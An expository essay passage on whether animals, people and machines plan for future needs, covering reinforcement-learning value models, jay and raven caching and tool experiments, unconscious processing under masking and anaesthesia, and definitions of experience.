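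Suppose an ape has to take a tool, carry it to an apparatus and use it there to get food. Let α be 0.5 and the value of the food be 10, with all other values starting at 0. On the first trial, the ape takes the tool and carries it to the apparatus. The value of taking the tool stays at 0, because being at the apparatus still has a value of 0. The ape then uses the tool and gets the food, so the value of being at the apparatus rises by 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5.

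On the second trial, taking the tool leads to a situation worth 5, so the value of taking it rises by 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5. The value of the apparatus then rises to 7.5. On the third trial, the value of taking the tool rises by 0.5 × (7.5 − 2.5) = 2.5, to 5.

Lind turns values into choices by making the chance of each action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. An ape choosing between the tool and three useless objects worth 0 will pick the tool 25 per cent of the time after the first trial, 80 per cent after the second and 98 per cent after the third. By then it reliably takes a tool that it can't use until later, but nothing it has stored describes what will happen later. The tool's value of 5 contains no information about an apparatus or which food the ape will get.

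The ape needs the second equation to learn this. With the first equation alone, and no *w*, the value of taking the tool would stay at 0 no matter how often the ape got the food, because food never follows that action directly.

### Spoiling the food

A model-based planner stores different information. As Daw explains in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, it learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and how rewarding each situation is. It computes the value of an action from these only when it has to choose. If R(s) is the reward in situation *s*, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, then, leaving out any discount for delay,

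Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers every situation that could come next, and "max" selects the best action in each. In the tool example every step is certain, so a planner that knows the steps computes a value of 10 for taking the tool.

Now suppose the ape eats the same food somewhere else and becomes ill, so that the food's worth drops from 10 to 0. The planner's formula gives 0 for taking the tool, so a planner stops taking it at once. An ape with cached values still has a 5 stored for taking the tool, because its illness had nothing to do with the tool. It must go through the sequence again and find the spoiled food before its stored values can fall. The table continues the example for four more trials.

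| Trial | Food | Worth of the apparatus afterwards | Value of taking the tool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | good | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | good | 8.75 | 5 |
| 4 | spoiled | 4.38 | 6.88 |
| 5 | spoiled | 2.19 | 5.63 |
| 6 | spoiled | 1.09 | 3.91 |
| 7 | spoiled | 0.55 | 2.5 |

On the fourth trial, the value of taking the tool even rises, because the ape reaches the apparatus, whose value is still 8.75, before it reaches the food.

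Psychologists use this difference in a test called outcome devaluation. In an experiment published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and also gave them another kind for free. With no lever present, they then made some rats averse to the lever's pellets and others averse to the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, it produced no pellets, so they couldn't relearn anything by eating. The rats averse to the lever's pellets pressed less than the others. The rats must have stored which pellets came from the lever, since a single value for pressing would have been the same in both groups.

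The rat needs only two pieces of information to pass this test: that pressing the lever produces this kind of pellet, and that this kind of pellet is now bad. It doesn't have to represent when the pellet will arrive or represent itself eating it. A program that stores both facts in a short table could also pass.

Failing the test shows even less. Daw notes that heavily trained rats keep working for food they don't currently want, while less practised rats stop. People also act from habit. William James described a man who went upstairs to change for dinner and ended up in bed in his nightgown. The man could presumably plan, and nothing suggests that he was unconscious at the time.

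An animal that stores food might pass a devaluation test by association alone, so Clayton and Dickinson designed an experiment to rule this out. In one version, scrub jays hid three peanuts and three pieces of dog kibble in each of two trays. They recovered the peanuts from the first tray and the kibble from the second. The researchers then fed the jays powdered kibble to make kibble less attractive. The jays had handled peanuts six times at the first tray and three times at the second, so if they had relied on simple association, they would have favored the first. Instead they searched more in the second tray, the only one that should still have held peanuts.

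### Needs that have not arrived yet

Those jays presumably wanted peanuts while searching for them. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis formulated in 1997 from the work of earlier researchers, only humans can act to meet a need they don't currently have.

We can treat a need as an internal quantity, such as blood sugar or battery charge, that makes certain actions more likely when it is low. A system acts for an absent need if it selects an action because its model of the world predicts that this quantity will be low later, although it isn't low now. People often describe an absent need as one that the animal doesn't yet *feel*, but that would bring experience into the definition.

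In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight scrub jays. Yong (2008) describes the procedure in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. Each jay went without food overnight and spent two hours the next morning in one of two rooms. The jays always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. After the jays had spent three mornings in each room, the researchers gave them whole pine nuts one evening and put trays of sand in both rooms. The jays hid three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

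The jays had only this one chance to store anything, so they can't have learned from earlier attempts that the room without breakfast was a good place for nuts. But they might have preferred to store food in a room they associated with hunger. So in a second experiment, the researchers served breakfast in both rooms, with peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it.

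Neither experiment varied how much the birds wanted the food while they were hiding it. Other studies did, by first feeding jays one food until they lost interest in it. According to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021), the birds reportedly still preferred to store that food if they were going to lack it later. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that Suddendorf and Corballis disputed this for scrub jays, arguing that the birds hadn't preferred to store the food they would later want more. The jays in these studies also stored food in several rounds, so in later rounds they may have repeated whatever had worked before.

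Amodio and colleagues consider the possibility that the jays in Raby's study simply spread their food around. A jay might store less of a food wherever it has often found that food, without predicting anything about tomorrow. This habit could be useful because a thief that raids one place won't get everything.

To test this, they let nine Eurasian jays visit three compartments in rotation over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A jay that found peanuts in compartment A on day 1 would find macadamia nuts there on day 4 and peanuts again on day 7. If the jay evens out the two foods in each compartment, it should store macadamia nuts in A, where they have appeared less often. If it instead predicts the next food, it should expect macadamia nuts in A on day 10 and store peanuts there.

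The jays instead spread their stores about evenly over the three compartments, and did so again in a second experiment that alternated food with no food. The result counts against both explanations, but this was a demanding test of planning. A jay may be able to expect hunger in a room where it has been hungry every morning, but be unable to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day one.

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) tested Canada jays with a procedure like Raby's. The birds stored food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub jays had done. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, suggest that the study's sample of six birds may have been too small. A small sample explains a missing effect better than a reversed one, although chance can reverse an effect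 in so few birds. Canada jays may also have different storing habits from scrub jays.

Brea and colleagues also simulated jays that remember what they have stored but don't plan. Under one of their learning rules, a jay that is hungry for a food while near a possible storage site slowly becomes more inclined to store that food there. After several hungry mornings in the room where it gets no breakfast, it stores more nuts there without representing the next morning.

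### Apes and ravens that keep a tool

Apparent planning is harder to explain as an evolved habit in experiments with tools, because natural selection is unlikely to have given ravens a habit of saving bottle caps for people. Lind describes two such experiments in detail.

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward by inserting a tube into an apparatus, or by using a hook to reach a bottle. In each test, an ape could see the apparatus but not reach it, and had to choose between the right tool and three useless objects. The researchers then sent the ape to a waiting room and cleared away whatever it had left behind. After an hour, or 14 hours in one experiment, the ape could return and use the tool if it had taken it. The apes chose the right tool more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

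Mulcahy and Call added a control experiment to rule out simple reward learning. New apes received the reward if they came back with the hook, but they didn't get to use the hook. If rewards for carrying a hook were enough to explain the earlier results, these apes should have learned to carry it too, but they brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials. Lind replies that the control also made the connection between hook and reward harder to learn, because the reward came long after the ape had picked up the hook and didn't depend on using it.

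In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar experiments with ravens. The birds learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus and by giving a bottle cap to a person. They had at least 35 training trials with the cap, and five minutes to learn that some other objects never produced food. They then chose between the useful object and three useless ones, and waited 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use what they had chosen. In some experiments the options included a small, immediate treat. The ravens usually preferred the stone or the cap to the treat, and by the last two experiments they almost always chose correctly.

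The same year, the psychologist Jonathan Redshaw and two colleagues argued that the results had simpler explanations. The ravens had learned before the tests that the stone and the cap led to food and that the other objects didn't. They could therefore have picked the right object because of its past link with food, without considering its future use. Osvath and Kabadayi replied that ravens do plan flexibly. They defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn disposition.

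Lind points out that his learning rule can produce behaviour that fits this definition. He simulated both studies with 500 animals each, a learning rate of 0.2, a main reward worth 6 and a small treat worth 2. The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance. They also preferred them to the treat, because repeated rewards had raised the learned worth of a stone or a cap above 2. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real studies, because they had more training and had learned which objects were useless. When Lind removed the second equation, the simulated ravens increasingly took the treat and failed to learn which object to save.

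*Episodic memory in animals?* counts the ape and raven studies, along with Raby's, as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But the apes and ravens presumably wanted the food both when they chose the tool and when they used it, so even if they planned, they may not have been planning for a need they didn't yet have.

### Does a matching simulation show how the animal did it?

A pupil who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 gives the same answer as one who works it out. To tell them apart, a teacher has to ask for a product that neither has learned by heart. Similarly, an animal that plans and one that relies on cached values will both take the tool that has always led to food. Lind concludes only that such learning can't be ruled out, and his simulations don't support a stronger claim.

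A simulation's match with real data also means less the more its settings can be adjusted to fit. Brea and colleagues adjusted the settings of their simulated birds separately for each of the 28 experiments they modelled, and no single set of settings fitted them all. The simulations reproduced about half of the main statistical results with as many birds as in the real studies, and 85 to 90 per cent with ten times as many. A rival simulation, in which birds replayed remembered events before deciding where to store food, matched the data no better. Lind used the same settings throughout, so his match is less likely to come from adjusting them. However, his simulated ravens did worse with the stone than real ravens, and his simulated apes did better than real apes in the control experiment.

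Rats pass the devaluation test, so they seem capable of a limited form of model-based planning, and an ape might well be too. Some researchers would still prefer the cached-value explanation because it is simpler, but that would be a good reason only if model-based planning were otherwise unknown in animals.

A devaluation test would be more informative than further matches. Researchers could teach a raven to exchange a stone for one treat and a bottle cap for another. With neither object present, they could then let the raven eat its fill of the first treat. Finally, they could offer it both objects without giving any more rewards. A raven that relied only on cached values would choose as before, whereas one that represented which treat each object brought should prefer the cap.

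*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* describes a test that comes close to this. The crows first saw which apparatus an experimenter was setting up and later had to choose an object to use with it. The sample was small because only four of the nine crows passed the initial training. Three of those four changed their choice depending on the apparatus they had seen, so they can't have relied on one fixed value for each tool. They could still have stored a separate value for each combination of tool and remembered apparatus.

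### Programs that search ahead

A chess program that searches ahead meets the definition of model-based planning. Its model is the rules of the game, which determine the position that each move leads to. Suppose it has two possible moves and compares positions that could follow them but may never occur. After the first move, the opponent can choose between a position worth +3 to the program and one worth −5. After the second, the opponent can choose between +1 and 0. If the opponent always picks what is worst for the program, the first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, so the program plays the second.

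We can give the program a devaluation test by changing the goal, for example to a version of chess in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. A program that searched to the end of the game would play differently on its next move. But chess has far too many positions for this, and Daw points out that a brain couldn't devote one neuron to each of them. Programs therefore usually search some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. Estimates learned from ordinary chess are cached values, and they will be wrong in the new game until the program relearns them.

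Lind cites the programs that beat human masters at Go and chess as examples of what associative learning can do, but those programs also searched ahead, so one program can combine both methods.

Language models write one small piece of text at a time, but they may still plan ahead. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line of one couplet, it had an internal representation of a word that could end the line, "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. It had apparently chosen the last word first and fitted the earlier ones to it. Language models can also write out plans for much longer tasks. Such a plan is evidence of planning only if it guides what the model goes on to do, which researchers can check by changing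 the plan and seeing whether the model's actions change too.

Machines can also prepare for a future need. An electric car's navigation system may plan a charging stop 300 kilometres ahead while the battery is nearly full, because it predicts the charge will run low. According to Davies and Clayton, rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail a test of planning for needs that differ from their present ones, although squirrel monkeys have passed it. This standard may therefore include the car but exclude some animals that most people consider conscious.

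### Imagining one's own future

Someone packing for Oslo in January may imagine shivering at a tram stop and pack a warm coat. Someone else may pack the same coat just because they know Oslo is cold. Both prepare for a need they don't have yet, so the packing doesn't show whether either of them imagined anything.

Tulving proposed a "spoon test" for this kind of foresight. As *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes it, an individual who has seen a task must later collect the right tool somewhere else and keep it in case the task comes up again. But the second traveller could pass by knowing which tool the task requires, and a robot could pass by storing a list of tasks and the tool for each.

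Hassabis and colleagues' study of patients with amnesia suggests that human imagination may depend partly on the same abilities as memory. But that wouldn't mean every planner has to imagine what it plans for. A scrub jay might store nuts because it predicts that it will be hungry in a certain room, without any experience of what that hunger would be like.

Imagining one's future can be defined without mentioning experience, as using a model of the world that includes oneself, but this definition also covers an electric car's navigation system that predicts the charge in the car's battery. To exclude the navigation system, the definition would have to require that imagined hunger or cold, for example, feel like something to whoever imagines it, and only a reader who already understands "experience" could apply that condition.

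## What people's brains do without reported experience

Unlike scrub jays, people can report what they experience, so researchers can look for things a human brain still does when the person reports no experience. If people can remember or predict something without experiencing it, those abilities don't require experience, at least in humans. Two apparent examples are blindsight, in which patients guess correctly about things they deny seeing, and learning to expect a shock after a masked picture. But such findings show this only if the person really experienced nothing, which is hard to establish.

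### Two ways of calling a stimulus unseen

Masking keeps people from seeing a very briefly shown stimulus by presenting another image close to it in time. In a typical experiment, a digit flashes on a screen, a mask covers it, and a visible second digit appears. The participant says whether the second digit is larger or smaller than 5. If that digit is 6, a hidden 8 tends to speed up the answer and a hidden 2 tends to slow it down, so the brain must have registered something about the hidden digit. Another method, continuous flash suppression, hides an object shown to one eye by showing rapidly changing patterns to the other.

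Researchers use two criteria to decide that a stimulus was unseen. The *subjective* criterion is met if the participant reports not seeing it. The *objective* criterion is met if the participant does no better than chance when forced to choose whether the hidden digit was larger or smaller than 5.

*Studying unconscious processing*, by Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, describes problems with both criteria. When two people have the same faint impression, a cautious one may deny seeing anything while a bolder one reports a glimpse. The objective criterion avoids this problem but can be too strict, because unconscious processing may produce correct guesses. By that criterion, a blindsight patient who identifies 80 of 100 letters counts as having seen them. To bring guesses down to chance, researchers may also have to weaken a stimulus so much that the brain barely responds to it.

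The objective criterion can also be too lenient. Participants who almost never see anything may get bored and stop trying. Or the question may be too hard, as when someone sees the eyes of a hidden face but can't tell whether it is a man's or a woman's.

### Remembering an unseen object

Working memory holds information for a few seconds so that a person can use it, for example to dial a phone number. People normally know what they are holding in mind. Some researchers believe that working memory can also hold things people never consciously saw, and several of their studies used the subjective criterion. When participants denied seeing a stimulus but later answered questions about it better than chance, the researchers concluded that the participants had remembered it unconsciously.

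*Working Memory and Consciousness* (2018) describes one such experiment, by Fredrik Bergström and Johan Eriksson. They hid objects by continuous flash suppression. After a delay, participants did a recognition task, said whether there had been an object at all, and then rated their experience on a four-step scale. The analysis of unseen objects included only trials with the lowest rating, "no perceptual experience". In a first session, with a delay of 5 seconds, participants did better than chance on both tasks. In a second session, in a brain scanner and with delays of 5 to 15 seconds, they did no better than chance on either. But a program could still detect from activity in their prefrontal and occipital cortex whether there had been an object.

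One objection is that participants saw some of the objects faintly. In the first session they could tell better than chance whether an object had been there, so some of them may have had an impression too weak to seem worth reporting. The objection is less persuasive for the scanner session, where they were only guessing, but their answers in that session showed no memory. The program also distinguished an object from no object, rather than one object from another. The brain had apparently kept a trace of something having been there, but the participants couldn't use it to answer.

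Someone who doesn't see an object may still guess immediately what it was and then consciously remember the guess. This would be an ordinary conscious memory, even though an unseen object caused it. Similarly, the blindsight patient hears himself say "vertical" and reasons from that.

Unconscious working memory also seems less flexible than conscious working memory. In a later experiment, participants had to remember an item that appeared among distractors. A cue indicated which side of the screen to expect it on, but was wrong on a fifth of the trials. On trials where participants didn't see the item, they did better than chance only if the cue was right.

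In their review *Neuroscientific Evidence for Processing Without Awareness*, Mudrik and Deouell (2022) conclude that the brain may keep information about unseen stimuli in memory. They also report that results are inconsistent, partly because studies differ in how they rule out awareness.

### Tones and stories under anaesthetic

A person under general anesthetic can't report anything at the time, and doctors normally assume that the person experiences nothing of the operation. Katlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, studied what the brain still does in this state. Their patients were having part of the temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. After removing the outer part, the surgeons paused and put a thin probe into the hippocampus, which they were going to remove next. The probe recorded the electrical activity of many single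 neurons at once. According to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*, all seven patients received propofol as their main anesthetic.

Some patients heard 300 short tones, one to three seconds apart. Four in five tones had the same pitch, and the rest were "oddballs" of a different pitch. For two patients, the researchers swapped the common and oddball pitches in another part of the experiment, so they could separate the effect of rarity from the effect of pitch.

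*Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives detailed results for the first five patients. A program that used the recordings could tell oddballs from ordinary tones with 52 to 56 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In one of the two patients, it couldn't do this reliably from the activity of neurons alone. The program became more accurate at detecting oddballs over about ten minutes, but at first it became less accurate at telling the two pitches apart.

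The researchers first called this change learning, but after referees objected, they called it plasticity, meaning a change in how the neurons respond. The referees suggested that the depth of anaesthesia might have changed, or that the probe might have lost some neurons and picked up others. The researchers replied that the anaesthetist had kept the depth steady, but they didn't have the monitor's records. Neurons may also respond less and less to a repeated tone, which makes a rare tone stand out even if the brain hasn't learned any pattern.

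Detecting oddballs doesn't take a complex mechanism either. When the researchers trained a simulated network only to tell two tones apart, its activity also came to distinguish rare tones from common ones. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, report that propofol suppresses responses to long-term novelty even at doses too low to make people unconscious. A sound has long-term novelty if it breaks a pattern built up over many trials, rather than just differing from the last few sounds. The neurons in the hippocampus may have responded only to the simpler difference from recent sounds.

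The results for speech are more surprising. Four patients listened to stories from a podcast, and the earlier version reports the first two in detail. Of 195 recorded units (single neurons or small groups that the probe couldn't separate), 191 responded differently to different parts of speech. Most distinguished nouns from other words, but only about one in twenty did so for verbs. A program correctly judged whether a word belonged to a given part of speech 56.5 per cent of the time on average, and whether it belonged to a given category of meaning 60.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would again give 50 per cent.

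Most of the units also tended to respond similarly to words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "cat". The researchers could therefore predict a unit's response to a new word from its responses to other words, although the average correlation was only 0.17. These results are hard to explain by sound alone, since "dog" and "cat" don't sound alike.

Activity during one word also carried information about the next few words. The neurosurgeon Sameer Sheth, one of the study's leaders, says in Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* that the brain appears to anticipate what comes next in a story. But this result could arise without prediction, because neighbouring words are related. "Butter" follows "peanut" far more often than "penguin" does, so a neuron that responds only to "peanut" carries information about "butter".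 A referee made a similar point, and Katlowitz and colleagues agreed that their results don't necessarily imply active prediction.

For comparison, the researchers added recordings from ten patients who heard the same podcasts while awake, and the results were similar. This makes it more likely that the activity under anaesthetic reflects ordinary language processing. It also means this activity can't be what distinguishes a conscious listener from an unconscious one.

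### What the patients may not have used

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine go too far in concluding that language comprehension and prediction don't require consciousness. Their program could extract a word's category from the hippocampus, but nobody showed that the rest of the patient's brain did so. Footprints in snow similarly carry information about shoe size even if nobody looks at them. Understanding a story normally allows a person to answer questions about it or be surprised by the ending, and none of the recordings show that the patients could do anything like this.

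The patients remembered none of the tones or stories afterwards, but they may have experienced something and forgotten it, as people forget most of their dreams. The review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* covers studies of "disconnected consciousness", in which a sedated or anaesthetised person has experiences cut off from their surroundings. The patients' lack of recall also doesn't show that the stories left no usable trace. Janna Helfrich, an anaesthesiologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that some patients recognise words from their operation better than chance without remembering hearing them. Such recognition would be better evidence that the brain had used the words.

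The study covers one main drug and one brain region, and the researchers don't know whether the results would hold for other anaesthetics, sleep or coma. The recordings are good evidence that the hippocampus can register some features of words under propofol. They are weaker evidence of learning, and they don't show that the patients understood anything.

### The measurement circle

To find out which functions require consciousness, researchers first have to know when people are conscious of something. They usually ask them. But answering is itself a function, and it depends on other functions, such as memory and decision-making.

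Suppose researchers want to know whether people can have an experience without remembering it five seconds later. They show an object, wait five seconds and ask whether the participant saw it. Anyone who saw the object and forgot it will say no, and the researchers will count it as unseen. Every experience in their data will then come with a memory, but only because their method left out forgotten experiences.

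Asking sooner would help in this case, but even an immediate answer takes some memory and a decision about what to say. Using the objective criterion doesn't avoid the circularity, because choosing the right answer is also a function. Using a pattern of brain activity doesn't avoid it either, if researchers chose the pattern because it usually occurs when people report seeing something.

This circle differs from a circular definition, because a person can understand the word "experience" and still have no independent way to check when someone is having one. How serious the problem is depends on what experience is. If experience is a kind of access, as some functionalists think, reports may be imperfect but they measure roughly the right thing. If Block is right that experience can occur without access, some trials that researchers call unconscious may include experience.

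Stockart and colleagues deal with this by defining conscious processing, for such experiments, as having an experience one could report if asked. They leave open whether there are also experiences that nobody could report. On that definition, an experiment can show what the brain does without *reportable* experience. Showing what it does without any experience requires an argument about Block's view.

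### How a noisy test lets aware people in

Even researchers who accept that definition can put people in the wrong group. Many studies exclude participants who score significantly better than chance on the objective test, then look for effects of the hidden stimulus in everyone else. But a short test can easily miss someone who saw a little.

Suppose 100 people take part in a masking experiment. Fifty see nothing of the hidden digits and are right 50 per cent of the time on average. The other fifty see them faintly and are right 60 per cent of the time on average. Everyone takes a test of 80 trials, and the researchers call people aware if they get at least 48 right, a score that someone who was only guessing would reach less than 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how many people we would expect the researchers to call unaware with 80 trials, and with 320 trials and a similar cut-off.

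| Group | People | Called unaware after 80 trials | Called unaware after 320 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| See nothing | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| See faintly | 50 | 23 | 1 or 2 |

With 80 trials, the "unaware" group has 71 members, and 23 of them, almost a third, saw the digits faintly. Now suppose that the hidden digits change the response times of those who see them faintly by 20 milliseconds, and have no effect at all on the others. The average effect in the "unaware" group is then

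(23 × 20 + 48 × 0) ÷ 71 ≈ 6.5 milliseconds

The researchers would report an unconscious effect even though there was none. The 23 people scored low partly through bad luck, and would average about 60 per cent if they took the test again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Selecting single trials by what participants say can cause the same error, since people sometimes press the wrong button or forget a glimpse.

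Eighty trials is a realistic length for an objective test of awareness. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies in which the objective test averaged about 82 trials, while the measure of processing averaged about 335. Longer tests help, but someone who is right 52 per cent of the time would usually still count as unaware after 320 trials.

### What 32 researchers agreed on

Stockart and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper to reduce such problems. The 32 researchers, who hold different theories of consciousness, discussed and voted on how to study unconscious processing. They adopted ten recommendations, each of which needed support from at least two-thirds of the group, and listed nine issues they couldn't agree on.

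They recommend using both a subjective and an objective measure, if possible on every trial of the main experiment. The objective question should be about the feature that is supposed to have the effect. If researchers think a hidden digit has an effect because it is larger than 5, they should ask participants whether it was larger than 5, not which digit it was. Researchers should also include trials with no hidden stimulus, to measure how often people report seeing one. The tests should have enough trials, and researchers should explain why errors in sorting people or trials can't account for their results.

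For the subjective measure, 78 per cent of the group preferred a scale with the steps "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear" and "clear", and 85 per cent agreed that a person who reports a brief glimpse shouldn't count as unaware. The minority replied that someone can glimpse a flash without experiencing the feature that matters, such as whether a digit is larger than 5. Either view can be right, depending on whether participants take "brief glimpse" to mean "I saw something but have no idea what" or "I vaguely saw the digit". Researchers therefore need to explain to participants precisely what the steps on the scale mean.

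Using both measures doesn't settle what to conclude when they disagree. If someone denies seeing a digit but answers correctly about it, they may have been too cautious to report seeing it, or unconscious processing may have guided the answer. Stockart and colleagues write that there is currently no definitive way to decide between these explanations, and that the question is partly theoretical. They recommend reporting the disagreement, which at least lets readers apply their own criterion.

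### Comparing the brain with the person's answers

Many studies of unconscious processing test separately whether participants' guesses differ from chance and whether brain activity differs between stimuli. When only the second result is significant, researchers conclude that the brain had information the person lacked. But the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant.

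In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* (2021), Stein, Kaiser and colleagues masked pictures of faces and houses so strongly that participants couldn't tell them apart, but activity in the visual cortex still differed between the two. In *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (2025), Streicher, Meyen and colleagues, including Stein, reanalysed one of that study's main results. They put the participants' answers and the brain data on a common scale, *d′*, where 0 is pure guessing. The answers scored 0.02 and the brain data 0.08, roughly equivalent to being right 50.4 and 51.6 per cent of the time. The difference was 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Since the interval includes zero, the brain data may have contained no more information than the answers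 did.

Joaquim Streicher, Sascha Meyen, Volker Franz and Timo Stein did the same for 80 conditions from 16 fMRI studies, all of which had claimed to find unconscious processing. Only eight conditions (10 per cent) showed significantly more information in the brain than in the answers, and two showed the reverse. At least one secondary account wrongly credits this result to a researcher called Randeniya.

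The eight positive conditions came from three studies. The largest difference was in a study of five people who were shown faces and houses hidden by continuous flash suppression. The participants' answers were at chance, but a program classified the pictures correctly from their brain activity 63.5 per cent of the time. Even that comparison may have favoured the brain data, because a program can use all the trials to work out how best to classify each one, while a participant has to answer each one as it comes.

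The reanalysis doesn't rule out unconscious processing in the other 72 conditions, because many of the objective tests had so few trials that they could easily miss a real difference. Streicher and colleagues also relied mostly on published summaries and used a single study to estimate how much people differ in sensitivity. They left out studies of working memory and didn't assess claims based on the subjective criterion. But their main point is convincing, because anyone who claims that the brain detects more than the person can report should compare the two.

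Studies may also miss effects because a hidden stimulus speeds up some people and slows down others, so that the average effect is zero. Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, tested this on data from 470 participants in which researchers had looked for 26 effects and found none. They concluded that individual differences were not hiding the effects.

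### Ways out of the circle

Researchers can avoid having to show that anyone was completely unaware by looking for a change that makes a hidden stimulus harder to see but increases its effect. With certain masks, lengthening the time between the stimulus and the mask can do this. If conscious seeing produced the whole effect, the effect should shrink as people saw less. Stockart and colleagues report that some models with a single process can still produce this pattern, and that researchers have mostly found it with simple stimuli. The pattern is good evidence that not all processing varies with what people see, but so far researchers can conclude little from it about memory for events or understanding a sentence.

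Researchers can also combine several measures and revise them together, as people did with thermometers and their own sense of hot and cold. They could start with trials on which a participant's report, forced choice and confidence agree, and look for brain activity that distinguishes seen from unseen stimuli on those trials. If the same activity appeared when a cautious participant denied seeing anything, that would be some reason to doubt the denial. If it often appeared on trials with no stimulus, that would be a reason to doubt the brain measure.

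Combining measures seems the most promising approach for healthy adults, because each measure has different weaknesses. Low motivation lowers forced-choice scores, for example, but doesn't make people's descriptions of a glimpse more cautious in the same way. Agreement between measures is therefore stronger evidence than a good result on any one of them. But the measures might all agree because they all depend on access. If a person had an experience that affected no report, choice or brain measure in the set, combining the measures would never reveal it. Block would regard this as a gap in the evidence, while a functionalist could reply that no such experience occurred.

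## Experience: definition by example, and whether functional definitions leave it out

Block and a functionalist must mean the same thing by "experience" to disagree about one that no report or brain measure picks up. The definitions so far don't tell a newcomer what the word means. The non-circular ones describe what a system does with information, and those that mention experience are useful only to a reader who already knows the word.

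### Pointing at experience

Most philosophers start from Nagel's phrase "something it is like", and Nagel added that it must be like something *for* the creature itself. But people also ask what joining the euro would be like for the British economy, and an economy feels nothing. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeats this example and adopts a more careful version from Stoljar, on which a mental state is conscious in Nagel's sense if there is some way that the person feels in virtue of being in it. Someone with a headache feels some way in virtue of having it, but nobody feels anything in virtue of a hair falling out. Stoljar's version excludes the economy, but it is still a definition by synonym, because "feels" here means "experiences".

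Block accepts that he can't define experience "in any remotely non-circular way", and he doesn't consider this an embarrassment. Philosophers have long tried to define concepts in terms of simpler ones, with so little success that he thinks nobody should expect such a definition of anything. It is hard, for example, to define "chair" so that it includes a beanbag and excludes a low wall. But Block admits that experience is harder to define than many other things, because all one can really do is point to it, whereas one can at least say that people make chairs to sit on.

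Pointing to examples can also go wrong. Searle pointed to the states of sentience or awareness that begin when a person wakes up and continue until they fall into a dreamless sleep or a coma. Block objects that this picks out too many things at once, because a person who has woken up is alert, can use information and can think about their own mind, as well as having experiences. Block compares this to a mistake by experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence, who used one term, roughly "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature. They tested whether two heat sources could melt paraffin and how much ice each could melt, and the two tests gave opposite answers about which source was hotter. A cup of boiling water, for instance, will melt paraffin that a warm bath won't, but the bath will melt far more ice.

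Block points to experience using rough synonyms and examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. He also describes it as the thing nobody yet knows how to explain in terms of the brain. He acknowledges that this description would stop working if someone found the explanation.

### Schwitzgebel's list of cases

Schwitzgebel developed this kind of pointing into a definition by example. He was replying to the philosopher Keith Frankish, who had posed a dilemma for anyone who believes in phenomenal consciousness. If they define it as something non-physical, or as something people can't be wrong about, it probably doesn't exist. If they drop all such claims, Frankish thinks they will end up describing an ordinary brain function.

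Schwitzgebel rejects the other three kinds of definition. He thinks experience has no component concepts, and even if it had some, listing them now would assume an answer that many researchers reject. Defining experience by its causal role has the same fault, since researchers disagree about what experience does, or whether it does anything. Synonyms such as "qualia" don't help because Frankish's dilemma applies to them too.

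The table shows some of the cases that Schwitzgebel uses instead.

| Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|
| The colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes | The earliest stages of the brain's processing of sound |
| "Happy Birthday" sung in your head | A picture that flashes for a few milliseconds before a mask covers it |
| Sudden fear in a near-accident on the road | The release of growth hormone |
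| Deliberately planning the best route to the far side of town | A standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45 |
| Thinking "what a jerk!" when someone is rude | Knowing that six times four is twenty-four, before anyone asks |
| Dreams | Dreamless sleep |

Experience is then the most obvious feature, in ordinary thinking about minds, that the positive cases have and the negative cases lack.

Neither planning nor knowledge separates the columns in this table. The person who works out a route and the person who intends to stop for lunch both have a plan that will affect what they do. But the second person may go all morning without thinking about lunch. Their intention can exist, and even get them to the canteen on time, without being an experience. The table therefore doesn't show which column an electric car's navigation system belongs in when it works out a route.

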